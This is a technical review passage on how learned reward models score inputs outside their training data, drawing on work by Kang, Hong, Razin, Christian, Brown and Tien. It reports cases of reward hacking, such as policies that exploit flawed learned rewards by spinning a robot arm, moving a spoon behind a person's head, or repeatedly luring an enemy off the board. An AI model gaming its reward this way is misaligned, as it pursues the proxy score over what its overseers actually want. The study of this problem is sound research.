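The first term is the total change in slope along the whole line. The second is the absolute value of the sum of the slopes at the far left and far right. It is included because a ReLU network needs weights even to produce a straight line. The function f(x) = x never bends, so its first term is 0, but its second term is 2 because the network needs one unit for the positive side and one for the negative side.

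Because of the second term, flattening the ends of the function can lower the penalty. In the calculated example, the slopes of the exact fit between two and five examples were 0.875, 0.625 and 0.375, so the slope changes by 0.5 within the data. Continuing the outer slopes in both directions adds no further change, but they sum to 1.25, and the penalty is the larger of the two figures. If the score instead stays flat beyond five examples, the total change in slope and the sum of the outer slopes are both 0.875, which gives the lowest possible penalty.

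A network could reach the same cost by keeping the slope of 0.375 beyond five examples and reducing the slope below two from 0.875 to 0.5. Any slope from 0 to 0.375 beyond five can achieve the minimum cost if the slope below two is adjusted to match. A line that turns down after five has a higher cost, which is 1.5 if the line falls steeply enough to reach the true reward at twelve. With these data, the smallest weights therefore allow a reward that levels off or keeps rising, but not one that falls.

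Savarese and colleagues trained one network with 20 units and another with 100 on the same ten points. Both reached the minimum penalty but learned different functions, so in a tie like this one, the details of training determine which function the network learns. A small change in architecture would break the tie. Hanin (2021), in *Ridgeless Interpolation with Shallow ReLU Networks in 1D*, studied networks with an extra linear unit. If the penalty leaves out this unit's weight, the unit can supply any straight line without adding to the penalty. Only changes in slope are then penalized, and the score with the smallest penalty in the example keeps rising by 0.375 per example.

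These calculations apply to networks with one input. *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets* (2019) extends the analysis to several inputs and finds that weight size corresponds to a different measure of smoothness, based on higher derivatives. The one-input formula shows how a weight penalty can influence extrapolation, but it does not predict what a particular reward model will do, because the score of a language-model answer depends on thousands of features.

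### Predictions that drift towards a constant

Kang and colleagues studied networks with many inputs, mostly image classifiers. They compared the networks' predictions on unfamiliar inputs with the best constant, which is the single output that would minimise the average training loss if the network ignored its input. For squared loss this is the average label, and for classification it is the frequency of each class in the training data.

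"Deep Neural Networks Tend to Extrapolate Predictably" reports experiments on eight datasets, seven of images and one of Amazon reviews. The image networks were convolutional, and the text network was DistilBERT, a small Transformer. The unfamiliar inputs included images with added noise or blur, sketches in place of photographs, and data from other countries and users. The paper measures unfamiliarity by how well a separate classifier can distinguish the new inputs from the training inputs. As the two became easier to distinguish, predictions generally moved closer to the best constant, the single output that minimizes average training loss when the input is ignored. This held for classification loss, squared loss and a loss for predicting a number together with its uncertainty.

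In one task, Kang and colleagues used a network to predict rewards for labelling images from CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. For each image, the network predicted the reward for every possible label and for declining to answer. A correct label earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 4, and declining earned 0. Guessing without using the image would therefore earn 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 points on average. As the researchers added noise to the images, the predicted rewards moved towards −3.5 for each label and 0 for declining. The system declined more often as a result, because guessing had the lower average reward. A standard classifier had no such average favouring declining, and it never declined.

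Kang and colleagues attribute this to the features inside the network. Each layer multiplies its input features by weights and adds biases. In the networks they examined, the features of training inputs lay mostly in the few directions to which the weights respond strongly. The features of unfamiliar inputs lay partly outside those directions, so the products were smaller, and they shrank further over several layers. By the last layers, the biases accounted for most of the output. When the researchers set the features at a late layer to zero, leaving only the biases, the output was close to the best constant.

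Kang and colleagues also found exceptions. When they altered handwritten digits to make a classifier fail, the features grew instead of shrinking, and the predictions moved away from the best constant prediction. They suggest that the alterations aligned the features with the network's weights.

The other exception was a network that estimated people's ages from photographs. Blurring the photographs moved its estimates towards the best constant, but adding random bright and dark pixels raised the estimates. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven skin texture as a sign of wrinkles, which would explain why more noise produced higher estimates. A reward model that had learned to associate long answers with quality could make a similar mistake.

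The evidence is weaker for text than for images. Kang and colleagues used only one text dataset, and they kept only the unfamiliar reviews that the network had misclassified, to make the shift larger. Classifiers tend to be less confident about inputs they get wrong, so this selection may itself have brought the network's outputs closer to the best constant prediction.

### Reconciling the two findings

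A network's score can keep changing linearly as an input moves further along a direction the network has learned, but return to a constant when the input is replaced or corrupted. Suppose the score is 0.5 + max(0, x), where x measures how far the input extends in one learned direction. An input with x = 2 scores 2.5. Doubling the input gives x = 4 and a score of 4.5. Replacing it with an equally large input at right angles to the learned direction gives x = 0, so the score falls to the bias, 0.5.

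Part of the theory in Kang and colleagues' paper uses ReLU networks without biases, in which doubling the input doubles the output. This is consistent with their theorem, which concerns inputs of limited size whose features fall outside the directions the weights respond to.

The number of inputs also matters. Xu and colleagues tested curved functions with one, two or eight inputs, whereas a CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. A single input can change along only one direction, but a random change to 3,072 inputs typically has less than 2% of its length along any given direction, so most random corruption barely moves the image along the directions the network has learned to respond to.

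*On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) gives a compatible account, in which a trained network's prediction is a sum of corrections made during training, and inputs in directions the training data did not cover receive weak or ambiguous corrections. When a network trained on handwritten digits classified printed ones, its accuracy was fairly high for seven of the ten digits and poor for 6, 7 and 9. Unfamiliar inputs can thus share some learned features with the training data, though how many varies by input.

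Rocha and colleagues explain the conflict differently. They note that a classifier's probabilities are bounded, that normalisation bounds a network's features, and that little more than the bias remains for distant inputs in many dimensions. They therefore expect unlimited growth only in networks with unbounded outputs and no normalisation. But some evidence doesn't fit this strict division. Kang and colleagues also saw predictions drift towards a constant with squared loss, which doesn't limit the output, and saw features shrink in the same way in networks without normalisation. The direction of the change seems to matter as well as the kind of network.

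Unlike random noise, policy training favours changes that raise the score. In that respect it resembles altering the digits, whose features grew with the change. The resemblance is limited because a policy has to produce text that a language model can write, while someone altering an image can change any pixel. Still, a policy trained to exploit a reward model may succeed even if the model's scores drift towards a constant under random corruption.

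### From squared loss to comparisons

None of these experiments trained a network on comparisons. Xu et al. and Ziomek et al. used squared loss, and their proofs rely on it. Kang et al. used squared loss, classification loss and a loss for numerical predictions with uncertainty. Their theoretical analysis covers binary classification.

Some of the results depend only on the architecture, so they also apply to reward models. The output of a finite ReLU network eventually becomes linear along any straight line, whatever loss was used in training, and a tanh or sigmoid network has bounded outputs. The formula of Savarese and colleagues also holds for any loss, including the Bradley-Terry loss. The rate at which a very wide ReLU network becomes linear and the bound for layer normalisation were proved for squared loss, so both need separate evidence for reward models.

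Squared loss fits the network's slope at the edge of the data to numerical targets, while the Bradley-Terry loss fits it to win rates. If people always choose the longer answer, the slope can keep growing as training continues. If the network extrapolates in a straight line, its reward for answers longer than any in the data would grow too.

Reward models trained with the Bradley-Terry loss have no single best constant to drift towards, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the loss unchanged. For the same reason, plain gradient descent leaves the network's final bias at its starting value. The small penalty that Eisenstein and colleagues put on the scores would make zero the best constant.

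Without such a penalty, the comparisons don't determine whether the constant is above or below the scores of familiar answers. If it is below the scores of good familiar answers, the policy loses reward by producing text the network treats as unfamiliar. If it is above them, the policy gains reward from such text, even though the score has stopped rising.

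## Reward heads on language models

Most reward models for text are language models with a new final layer. The network splits the prompt and answer into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a list of d numbers, called a hidden state, at each position. An ordinary language model uses the last hidden state to predict the next token. A reward model passes it to a reward head instead, which computes

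r = w·h + b.

Here h is the last hidden state, whose numbers are the features mentioned earlier, w is a list of d weights, and b is a single number, the bias. The weighted sum w·h is linear in h, so if the score peaks at a moderate amount of some property of the input, h must depend nonlinearly on that property. Developers usually start from a pretrained language model and train its layers along with the head, so h depends on both the pretraining and the comparisons.

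### Where unfamiliar answers land

For two answers A and B, r(A) − r(B) = w·(h_A − h_B). The bias cancels, so it receives no gradient. Every constant score gives the same loss, so there is no single best constant for the scores of unfamiliar answers to revert to.

The ambiguity remains even without the bias. Suppose the hidden states of unfamiliar answers shrink towards zero, so that their scores do too. One network gives a good familiar answer 3 points and a bad one 1 point, while another gives them −1 and −3. Both networks predict an 88% probability that people prefer the good answer, so they have the same loss. But the first network scores unfamiliar answers below both familiar ones, while the second scores them above both.

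Public reward models differ widely in the level of their scores. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) scored every token in the vocabularies of ten models as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The models' average scores ranged from −30.4 to 16.6. Different training methods may explain part of this range, but two versions of one developer's 27-billion-parameter model averaged −30.4 and −9.3.

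The vocabularies include many word fragments and pieces of code, so these averages largely reflect answers that nobody would give. In two smaller models the averages were −5.3 and −6.8, while the highest-scoring answers, forms of "love" and "freedom", scored 4.6 and 3.4. So nonsense scored well below sensible answers in both models, although the loss guarantees this only if the comparisons include nonsense.

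### Setting the level with labels

Labels that rate single answers fix the absolute level of a reward model's scores. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, trained reward models based on Llama 2 7B to predict 1 for a correct answer to a quiz question and 0 for an incorrect one. They counted a question as unfamiliar if the pretrained model did poorly on it. Half the training answers to familiar questions were correct. The answers to unfamiliar questions were all correct in one training set and all incorrect in another. As new questions became less familiar, predictions moved towards 1 after training on the first set and towards 0 after training on the second, whether or not the answers were correct.

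In the earlier experiments on image networks, predictions reverted to the best constant for the whole training set, whereas here they reverted to the best constant for the unfamiliar training examples alone. Kang and colleagues explain that pretraining gives the network useful features for familiar questions, so it can fit each one individually. It lacks such features for unfamiliar questions, but can still lower the loss by predicting their typical label.

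They used this result to build "conservative" reward models, which give low scores to unfamiliar claims. The policies wrote biographies and plot summaries, earning 2 points for each true fact and losing 3 for each false one. The conservative reward model was based on Llama 2 7B and trained on answers from that same pretrained model. Llama's answers contain many errors on unfamiliar subjects, so most examples on those subjects received low labels. A standard reward model, trained on answers from GPT-3.5, greatly overestimated the reward of unfamiliar answers.

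With the conservative reward model, 64% of the facts in the policy's biographies were true, compared with 53% for the standard reward model and 47% without reinforcement learning. For plot summaries the figures were 80%, 54% and 45%.

This method does not carry over directly to comparisons. If both answers in a pair are full of unfamiliar claims, comparing them does not determine how high their rewards are overall. To lower both rewards, the data would need pairs in which an answer with unfamiliar claims loses to one without them.

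### A ceiling from normalisation

Many language models, including the Llama and Qwen families, apply root-mean-square normalisation after their last layer. It divides each number in the hidden state by the square root of the average squared number. The squares of the new numbers then average 1 and add up to d, so the hidden state has a norm, or length, of √d. The product of two lists is never larger than the product of their norms, which gives

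|w·h| ≤ ‖w‖√d.

If the head comes directly after this normalisation, every score lies within ‖w‖√d of the bias, for any input and any training loss. In practice, the normalisation also multiplies each number by a learned gain gᵢ. The same bound then holds with each weight wᵢ replaced by wᵢgᵢ.

This ceiling is very high. With 4,096 numbers in the hidden state and weights of norm 1, scores can range from −64 to 64, while a difference of only 5 points means a predicted probability above 99%. The score can also keep rising towards the ceiling. Suppose the hidden state is (t, 1) before normalisation, where t grows with the number of examples in an answer. With weights (1, 0), the score is √2·t / √(t² + 1). It is 1.00 at t = 1, 1.26 at t = 2 and 1.39 at t = 5, and it keeps rising towards 1.41. Each extra example therefore still raises the policy's reward, but by less each time, and a penalty for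 leaving the starting policy could eventually outweigh the gain.

Normalisation can also make the score rise and then fall. With weights (1, 1), the same hidden state gives a score of 1.41 at t = 0, 2 at t = 1 and 1.79 at t = 3, because a larger t now shrinks the contribution of the other number. With both sets of weights, the score rises between t = 0 and t = 1, so comparisons from that range alone might not show whether it falls later.

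### Spread in the hidden states

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, argue that training with the Bradley-Terry loss spreads the hidden states too widely. Their reward head has no bias term, and its weights start at random values with a norm of about 1. The gradient for these weights is proportional to both the difference between the two hidden states, which is small early in training, and the predicted probability of the wrong choice, which is small later. The weights therefore change little. In four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, their norm was still close to 1 after training.

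The reward differences must then grow mainly through the hidden states. The distance between the hidden states of chosen and rejected answers grew steadily during training, much more for some pairs than for others. Hong and colleagues propose that excessive spread in hidden-state norms is a major cause of overoptimisation.

The plotted norms of h run from about 174 to 186 for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and from about 91 to 93 for a Llama 3.2 model of the same size. These exceed √d, which is about 45 for Qwen and 55 for Llama. The paper describes h only as the "last hidden state", which could mean the state before or after the final normalisation. If it means the state after, the learned gains would account for the larger norms, and the bound would hold with the gains included. The narrow range for Llama fits this reading, since normalisation removes most differences in norm.

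The narrow range also weakens the proposed explanation. If a hidden state's norm rises by 2% and its direction stays the same, its score also rises by 2%, say from 5 to 5.1. Even across the Qwen range, the score would change by only about 7%. Most of the variation in scores must therefore come from the directions of the hidden states, and the spread in norms may be more a result of overoptimisation than its cause.

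Hong and colleagues' remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation, adds a small multiple of m² to the loss, where m is the average of all the scores in a training batch. Eisenstein and colleagues put a similar penalty on each pair rather than on the whole batch. With the added term, a model that gives every answer the same score has the lowest loss when that score is zero. If the scores of unfamiliar answers reverted to zero, those answers would score about as well as the average training answer and worse than a typical chosen one.

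Hong and colleagues say the penalty restrains extreme scores, but its formula only partly supports this. For a batch of N pairs with mean score m, the slope of m² with respect to every score is m/N. (The gradient printed in the paper has the answer's own score in place of m.) A batch with one score of 50, one of −50 and the rest at zero therefore incurs no penalty. The penalty does discourage wide spreads indirectly, because they make batch averages fluctuate more. If the scores were independent, the expected penalty for a batch of 128 pairs would include 1/256 of their variance.

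### Tests of the zero-sum penalty

To test the penalty, Hong and colleagues trained reward models on 51,200 pairs of answers written by 17 language models. An existing reward model, ArmoRM, supplied all the labels, which stood in for true preferences. The test sets had new prompts, answers from four new language models, both, or neither.

The table gives the percentage of pairs that each reward model ranked in the same order as ArmoRM. For every row except the top one, the paper reports a rank correlation, Kendall's τ, and the percentage is calculated as (1 + τ)/2.

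| Test answers | Qwen2.5 3B, plain loss | Qwen2.5 3B, with penalty | Llama 3.2 3B, plain loss | Llama 3.2 3B, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same prompts, same writers | 85.0% | 85.4% | 84.8% | 84.9% |
| New prompts | 85.3% | 86.0% | 84.0% | 85.1% |
| New writers | 79.6% | 80.0% | 81.0% | 82.0% |
| New prompts and writers | 79.4% | 80.5% | 80.5% | 81.5% |

Accuracy barely fell on new prompts, but with the plain loss it fell about four to five points on answers from models absent from the training data. The penalty recovered about a point at most. Part of the drop may occur because the new models' answers are closer in quality and harder to rank. Still, a policy in training is also a new model, so the result suggests that its answers can fall outside the data even when its prompts do not.

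Three alternative losses give mixed support for the explanation based on norms. A loss that pushes chosen and rejected scores further apart did worse than the plain loss, as Hong and colleagues predicted. A loss that gives no further benefit for differences above a fixed margin occasionally did better. But dividing out the size of the scores gave the worst results in every test, so their size must carry useful information.

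The penalty also helped when the reward models were used to train a policy. The policy's ArmoRM score stopped improving in the second half of training with the plain reward model but kept rising with the penalised one.

A larger experiment compared reward models trained with and without the penalty, both using Llama 3.1 8B and a public dataset of about 80,000 pairs. Without the penalty, the hidden states varied in effectively 23 directions on the training data and 34 on a separate benchmark, RM-Bench. With it, they varied in about 33 to 34 on both. So on new answers, the hidden states of the model without the penalty varied in directions they had hardly used in training, where the comparisons do little to constrain the score.

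Overall accuracy on RM-Bench barely changed, from 70.1% to 70.2%. Accuracy on pairs with subtle differences rose from 47.8% to 52.1%, but accuracy on easy pairs fell from 88.4% to 85.0%.

Policies trained with these two reward models differed more in answer length than in quality. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that adjusts for answer length, the starting policy had an average answer length of 2,247 and a win rate of 2.59%. The policy trained with the plain reward model had an average length of 2,180 and a win rate of 8.41%, and the one trained with the penalised model had an average length of 1,337 and a win rate of 9.02%.

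The comparison isn't fully controlled, because Hong and colleagues trained the penalised reward model themselves but used the developer's public release of the plain one. The plain model also didn't make answers longer, so this experiment gave no sign that it over-rewarded length.

### Explicit and implicit rewards

The same language model can score answers without a reward head by using the implicit reward of direct preference optimisation, which is higher the more training has raised an answer's probability. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared this implicit reward with an explicit reward from a linear head, using the same language models, data and loss for both.

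They first worked out how one training step changes the reward of an answer outside the data, assuming that the hidden states stay fixed. For an explicit reward model, the change is

Δr = η σ(r(rejected) − r(chosen)) · h_new·(h_chosen − h_rejected),

where η is the step size. The reward rises if the new answer's hidden state is more closely aligned with that of the chosen answer than with that of the rejected one. An answer can therefore gain reward even if it shares no words with the chosen answer.

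The formula also shows how a single comparison can favour extreme amounts. Suppose one number in the hidden state equals the number of examples in the answer, nothing else differs, and people prefer three examples to two. The step then raises the score in proportion to the number of examples, so an answer with twelve gains four times as much as the chosen answer with three. Final normalisation would limit this growth, but training the whole network could weaken or strengthen it.

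An implicit reward depends more on the exact tokens than an explicit one does. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to one, so making one wording more probable can make another wording with the same meaning less probable. In the extreme case of single-token answers and fixed hidden states, Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward model never does better than chance on pairs of tokens absent from its training data. An explicit reward model can rank such pairs correctly if the hidden states separate good answers from bad ones in a consistent direction.

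In a controlled test, explicit and implicit reward models were trained to prefer answers that agreed with a statement over answers that disagreed. Both were perfectly accurate on the original wordings. On paraphrases, the explicit models remained perfect, while the implicit models chose correctly only about 2% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so training had reversed the implicit models' preference for the new wordings. These figures are averages over four language models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

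The gap was smaller and less consistent on realistic data. After training on the instruction-following dataset UltraFeedback, explicit models were more accurate than implicit models on held-out pairs (75.2% against 64.6%) and on paraphrased or translated answers (66.5% against 60.2%). But implicit models were more accurate on mathematics and code (72.0% against 62.1%). These figures are averages over six language models with up to 8 billion parameters. Implicit models' reliance on surface tokens explains their weakness on paraphrases, but Razin and colleagues do not explain why these models did better in new subject areas.

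They also ruled out the idea that implicit models do worse because they must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. In one test, the models had to identify routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. The implicit models identified correct routes with 99.3% accuracy but could not generate any.

All of these tests measure accuracy, not how a score changes as an attribute grows. Both kinds of model learned from the same comparisons, so their different results still show that how a network computes its reward affects how it scores new answers. The implicit reward sums contributions from individual tokens, which also raises a separate question about length growth in direct preference optimisation.

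### Preferences inherited from the base model

An explicit reward model relies on hidden states that its pretrained base model had already learned to produce. If the comparisons don't settle a preference, the base model can influence it. In the word-scoring experiment from 2025, one developer's reward model based on Google's Gemma 2 ranked "love" highest, while another based on Meta's Llama 3.2 ranked "freedom" highest. Across all ten models, the choice of base model was associated with differences in rankings, but its separate contribution was small once Christian and colleagues also accounted for the models' positions on a public leaderboard.

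Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined the difference more closely using a list of words that psychologists associate with agency, such as "success" and "skills", or with communion, such as "friends" and "relationships". Ten public reward models ranked these words as answers to 54 questions about the best or worst thing. On questions about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. On questions about the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations.

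The probabilities that Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B gave to these words followed the same pattern, both before and after instruction tuning, which trains a language model to follow requests. The difference therefore existed before any reward modelling.

Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from the instruction-tuned versions of these two models, using the same comparisons and settings for both to rule out differences in data or method. When they trained on about 77,000 pairs, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the start, narrowed early in training, and stabilised about a third of the way through without closing. The labels cannot explain the remaining difference because they were the same for both.

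In runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another dataset, the gap shrank as the number of pairs grew, and about 100,000 or more seemed necessary to mitigate it. But reward models based on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both of the others after 100,000 pairs. A large gap also remained between public Llama and Gemma reward models trained on more than 630,000 pairs. Their training included an extra term that preserves the language model's ability to generate text, which may have preserved the original bias as well.

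Most of these tests used one-word answers, unlike the long replies in typical preference data, and the paper does not measure how many comparisons involve agency or communion. Its controlled runs therefore show that the base model affects the ranking, but not how much of the effect occurs because the preference data has few relevant comparisons. They also test which values a reward model favours, not whether its score keeps rising with the amount of something.

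## Simulated robots: rewards learned from ranked behaviour

Researchers who study reward models for text rarely know the true reward, so they check scores against ratings from people or another model. For a simulated robot, a programmer writes the true reward, such as the robot's forward speed. Researchers can hide that reward, train a reward model on comparisons, and test the model's scores against it on behaviour unlike anything in the training data.

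Two early experiments trained policies on rewards learned from ranked behaviour, with opposite results. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, learned rewards from poor performances, and the resulting policies usually did much better than the best performance in the data. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, learned rewards that ranked held-out comparisons almost perfectly, but the resulting policies failed. The two papers share an author, Daniel Brown, and use nearly the same method. Both use small networks, and most of their labels come from a program that knows the true reward.

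### Learning from ranked demonstrations

A demonstration is a recording of a person or program attempting a task. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from demonstrations, usually by looking for one under which the demonstrator's behaviour is nearly optimal. A policy trained on such a reward gains little by doing the task better than the demonstrator.

Trajectory-ranked reward extrapolation (T-REX), developed by Brown and colleagues, learns a reward that explains why some demonstrations rank above others. A network assigns a reward to each moment of a demonstration, and a clip's score is the sum of its rewards. The difference between two clips' scores goes into the Bradley-Terry formula, and training lowers the same log-loss as for text. The demonstrations can all be poor, as long as some are better than others.

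Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on three simulated robots, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant, whose task is to move forward as fast as possible without falling. To make demonstrations, they briefly trained a policy on the true reward and recorded it at regular intervals. They ranked the recordings by total true reward and kept only the worst ones. They then drew 5,000 pairs of 50-step clips from these and labelled each pair by the ranks of the recordings the clips came from.

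The learned reward was the average of five ReLU networks. The policy also received the simulator's standard penalty on effort. This penalty cannot explain the results, because a policy trained on it alone did not move forward. The table gives the distance each robot travelled, in the simulator's units.

| Robot | Demonstrations used | Best demonstration | Policy trained on learned reward | Policy trained on true reward |
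|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | worst 9 | 12.5 | 46.9 | 199.1 |
| HalfCheetah | worst 12 | 45.0 | 61.6 | 199.1 |
| HalfCheetah | worst 24 | 89.9 | 143.4 | 199.1 |
| Hopper | worst 9 | 3.7 | 15.1 | 15.9 |
| Hopper | worst 12 | 5.4 | 10.1 | 15.9 |
| Hopper | worst 18 | 8.0 | 15.8 | 15.9 |
| Ant | worst 12 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 182.2 |
| Ant | worst 40 | 54.6 | 7.3 | 182.2 |

The policy beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight tests. In the nine worst HalfCheetah recordings, the robot crawls. The policy learned a similar crawl that took it 3.7 times as far, but still less than a quarter of the distance reached with the true reward.

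Brown and colleagues also used eight Atari video games, with 12 recordings of each. The network received the screen images with the score and remaining lives hidden. In the best of three training runs, the policy scored higher than the best demonstration in seven games, and more than twice as high in four. It scored 221 in Breakout, where the best demonstration scored 32, but zero in Hero, where the best demonstration scored 13,235.

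Two design choices in the Atari tests already favoured progressing further and surviving longer. In most games, the clip from the better recording started no earlier than the clip from the worse one. Brown and colleagues note that this encourages rewards that rise as a game progresses. They also passed the learned reward through a sigmoid before training the policy, so every step earned between 0 and 1 and surviving longer always added to the total.

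### Scores beyond the best demonstration

A policy can do well even if its learned reward extrapolates badly, so Brown and colleagues also tested the reward directly. They plotted predicted against true returns for recordings of much better behaviour than any in the training data. Because they rescaled the predictions to the range of the true returns, the plots show whether predicted returns keep rising with true returns, but not whether they are the right size.

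When the reward model was trained on each robot's worst set of demonstrations, its predicted returns tracked the true returns closely for HalfCheetah and Hopper and less closely for Ant. In Atari, the extrapolation was accurate for Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Seaquest and Space Invaders, but less accurate for Pong, Q*bert and Hero.

A policy can score well even when its learned reward extrapolates poorly. In Q*bert, one such policy scored 32,346 points, compared with 800 for the best demonstration. It scored repeatedly by luring an enemy off the edge of the board, which never happened in the demonstrations. In Pong, the learned reward favoured long games that neither side clearly won.

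T-REX also failed on some recordings of human beginners. It scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge, where the best beginner scored 2,600, and 551 in Ms Pacman, where the best beginner scored 1,360. Brown and colleagues point out that these games, like Hero, involve navigating a maze and balancing several objectives, such as collecting objects and avoiding enemies. Doing more of one thing leads to a high score less reliably in such games than in a race.

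A follow-up by Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, gives a condition under which a policy is guaranteed to beat its demonstrator. The demonstrator's return must fall short of the best possible return by more than

ε_Φ + 2e / (1 − γ).

Here e is the largest error in the learned reward at any state, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The term ε_Φ measures how much the features that the learned policy encounters differ from those that the best policy encounters. If e is 0.01 and γ is 0.99, the second term is 2, so the demonstrator must fall short of the best policy by more than 2 + ε_Φ. Because e covers every state, including those no demonstration reaches, the comparisons alone cannot establish that the condition holds.

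The same paper's method, D-REX, doesn't need a person to rank anything. It trains a policy to imitate the demonstrations, then replaces a growing share of the policy's actions with random ones and ranks the noisier recordings lower. The final policies beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks, all except Pong. To check that the learned reward was more than a bonus for staying alive, the researchers trained other policies with a reward of one point per time step. D-REX did better than those policies in every game except Pong.

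*SPLASH!* (2025) extends this approach and reports that a reward learned without the better recordings of a simulated game of capture the flag still extrapolated accurately to them. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) questions the approach, objecting that performance may not fall steadily with added noise in more complex tasks. It also warns that T-REX and D-REX keep the reward fixed while training a policy, which may then reach states absent from the demonstrations.

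### Why "more is better" can be right

In the locomotion tasks, the true reward rises with forward speed. Suppose the learned reward is w times speed. Any positive w ranks every speed correctly, including speeds far above those in the data, so comparisons between slow robots are enough to learn that w should be positive. The size of w affects only how speed is weighed against other terms, such as the penalty on effort.

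Under these conditions, it helps that ReLU networks tend to extrapolate linearly. If the learned reward had levelled off at the speed of the fastest demonstration, the policy would have earned no extra reward by going faster. A method that lowers the reward where there are few comparisons could also have kept the robots close to their demonstrations.

A learned reward can also be useful despite many wrong labels if it only has to increase in the right direction. Suppose people would always choose the faster of two clips, but 15% of the labels are wrong at random. The best-fitting reward difference is then ln(0.85 / 0.15), or about 1.73, smaller than with perfect labels but still positive. In Hopper, T-REX still worked with up to about 15% of pairs ranked in the wrong order. It also worked when Brown and colleagues ranked recordings by how late in training they were made, except with the larger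 set of Ant demonstrations.

When Amazon Mechanical Turk workers labelled the Atari recordings, between 59% and 88% of their majority choices were correct, depending on the game. The resulting policies still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. In Enduro, where the labels were least accurate, the policy scored almost nothing.

### Accurate rewards and failed policies

Tien and colleagues chose tasks that involve more than moving faster. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to move its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot arm brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching, it scratches a spot on a person's arm.

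They generated 324 recordings per task by adding different amounts of noise to a skilled policy, and labelled all 52,326 possible pairs using the true reward. The reward model was a network with two hidden layers. For each task, they trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

| Task | Held-out accuracy | Learned return: policy trained on learned / true reward | True return: policy trained on learned / true reward | Success rate: policy trained on learned / true reward |
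|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 | 10% / 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 277.2 / 124.0 | −27.4 / 128.9 | 60% / 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47.2 / 248.4 | 1% / 97% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward scored the policy trained on it higher than the much better policy trained on the true reward. Training did find behaviour that the learned reward scored highly, so poor policy training cannot explain the failures.

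More comparisons did not reliably improve the policy. As the dataset grew from 780 pairs to 52,326, success rose from 6% to 60% in Feeding but stayed near zero in Itch Scratching. In Reacher, the reward model's held-out accuracy rose from 93.9% to 96.6%, but the policy's true return fell from −13.3 to −42.7.

The Reacher policy folded its arm and spun very fast. In the training data, joint speed was slightly correlated with the true reward, and the learned reward rose slightly with speed. A small error like this becomes large at high speeds. Suppose a reward gives 5 points for reaching the target and 0.1 points per unit of speed. If speeds in the data stay below 10, speed adds at most 1 point and rarely changes which recording ranks higher. At a speed of 100, spinning earns 10 points, twice as much as reaching the target.

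Joint speed is a distractor feature, an input that does not affect the true reward but may correlate with it in the data. When Tien and colleagues removed all distractors from Reacher, the policy performed drastically better. It performed worse the more distractors they left in.

Noisy labels also hurt, even when validation accuracy stayed high. The researchers tried labels sampled from Bradley-Terry probabilities, labels that gave less weight to earlier rewards, label sets that left out pairs of poor recordings, and labels with 10% of choices reversed. In some tests, a reward model with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse behaviour than one with 98.5%. Noise that did little harm to the simple speed reward in Hopper was evidently more damaging here, perhaps because these rewards combine many inputs and weak correlations can compete with the right ones.

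Hidden variables caused a different failure. When the Feeding reward model received no information about the food, the policy trained on it brought the spoon near the mouth but spilled the food, and succeeded only 4% of the time. A policy with the same limited observations succeeded 99% of the time when trained on the true reward, so the missing information was needed only to learn the reward.

### The same function in two tasks

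The Feeding failure is the one most like learning a preference for a moderate amount from examples on only one side of that amount. Part of the true reward is the negative of the spoon's distance from the mouth, so it is highest at the mouth and falls in every direction. One of the network's inputs is the signed difference in position, which changes from negative to positive as the spoon passes the mouth. In most recordings, the spoon approached from the front.

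In a one-dimensional example, x is the spoon's position in metres, with zero at the mouth and negative values in front of it. The true score is −|x|, which equals x at every position in front of the mouth. A score of x therefore fits all comparisons between those positions as well as the true score does. Twenty centimetres behind the mouth, the true score is −0.2, but x is 0.2.

Tien and colleagues calculated how the learned reward would change with each input over a recording of the policy. The reward increased with the signed difference at a nearly constant rate, whereas a correct reward would have started to decrease once the spoon passed the mouth. The policy moved the spoon towards the head and even behind it.

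If x were a robot's forward speed, the rising score would be correct and the peaked one would make the robot slow down. In either task, both scores would fit data from only the near side of zero equally well. The rising score was right for HalfCheetah and wrong for Feeding because the true rewards differed on the far side, which the comparisons did not cover.

Tien and colleagues repeated their method on HalfCheetah and got a result closer to T-REX's. With 780 comparisons, the learned reward wrongly scored the policy trained on it above the better policy. With 52,326 comparisons, it gave the better policy 816 points and the policy trained on it 191. They think the result improved because the true reward is simple. It depends essentially on forward velocity, which the network received directly as an input. The policy trained on this reward still did poorly, which they attribute to the policy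 training.

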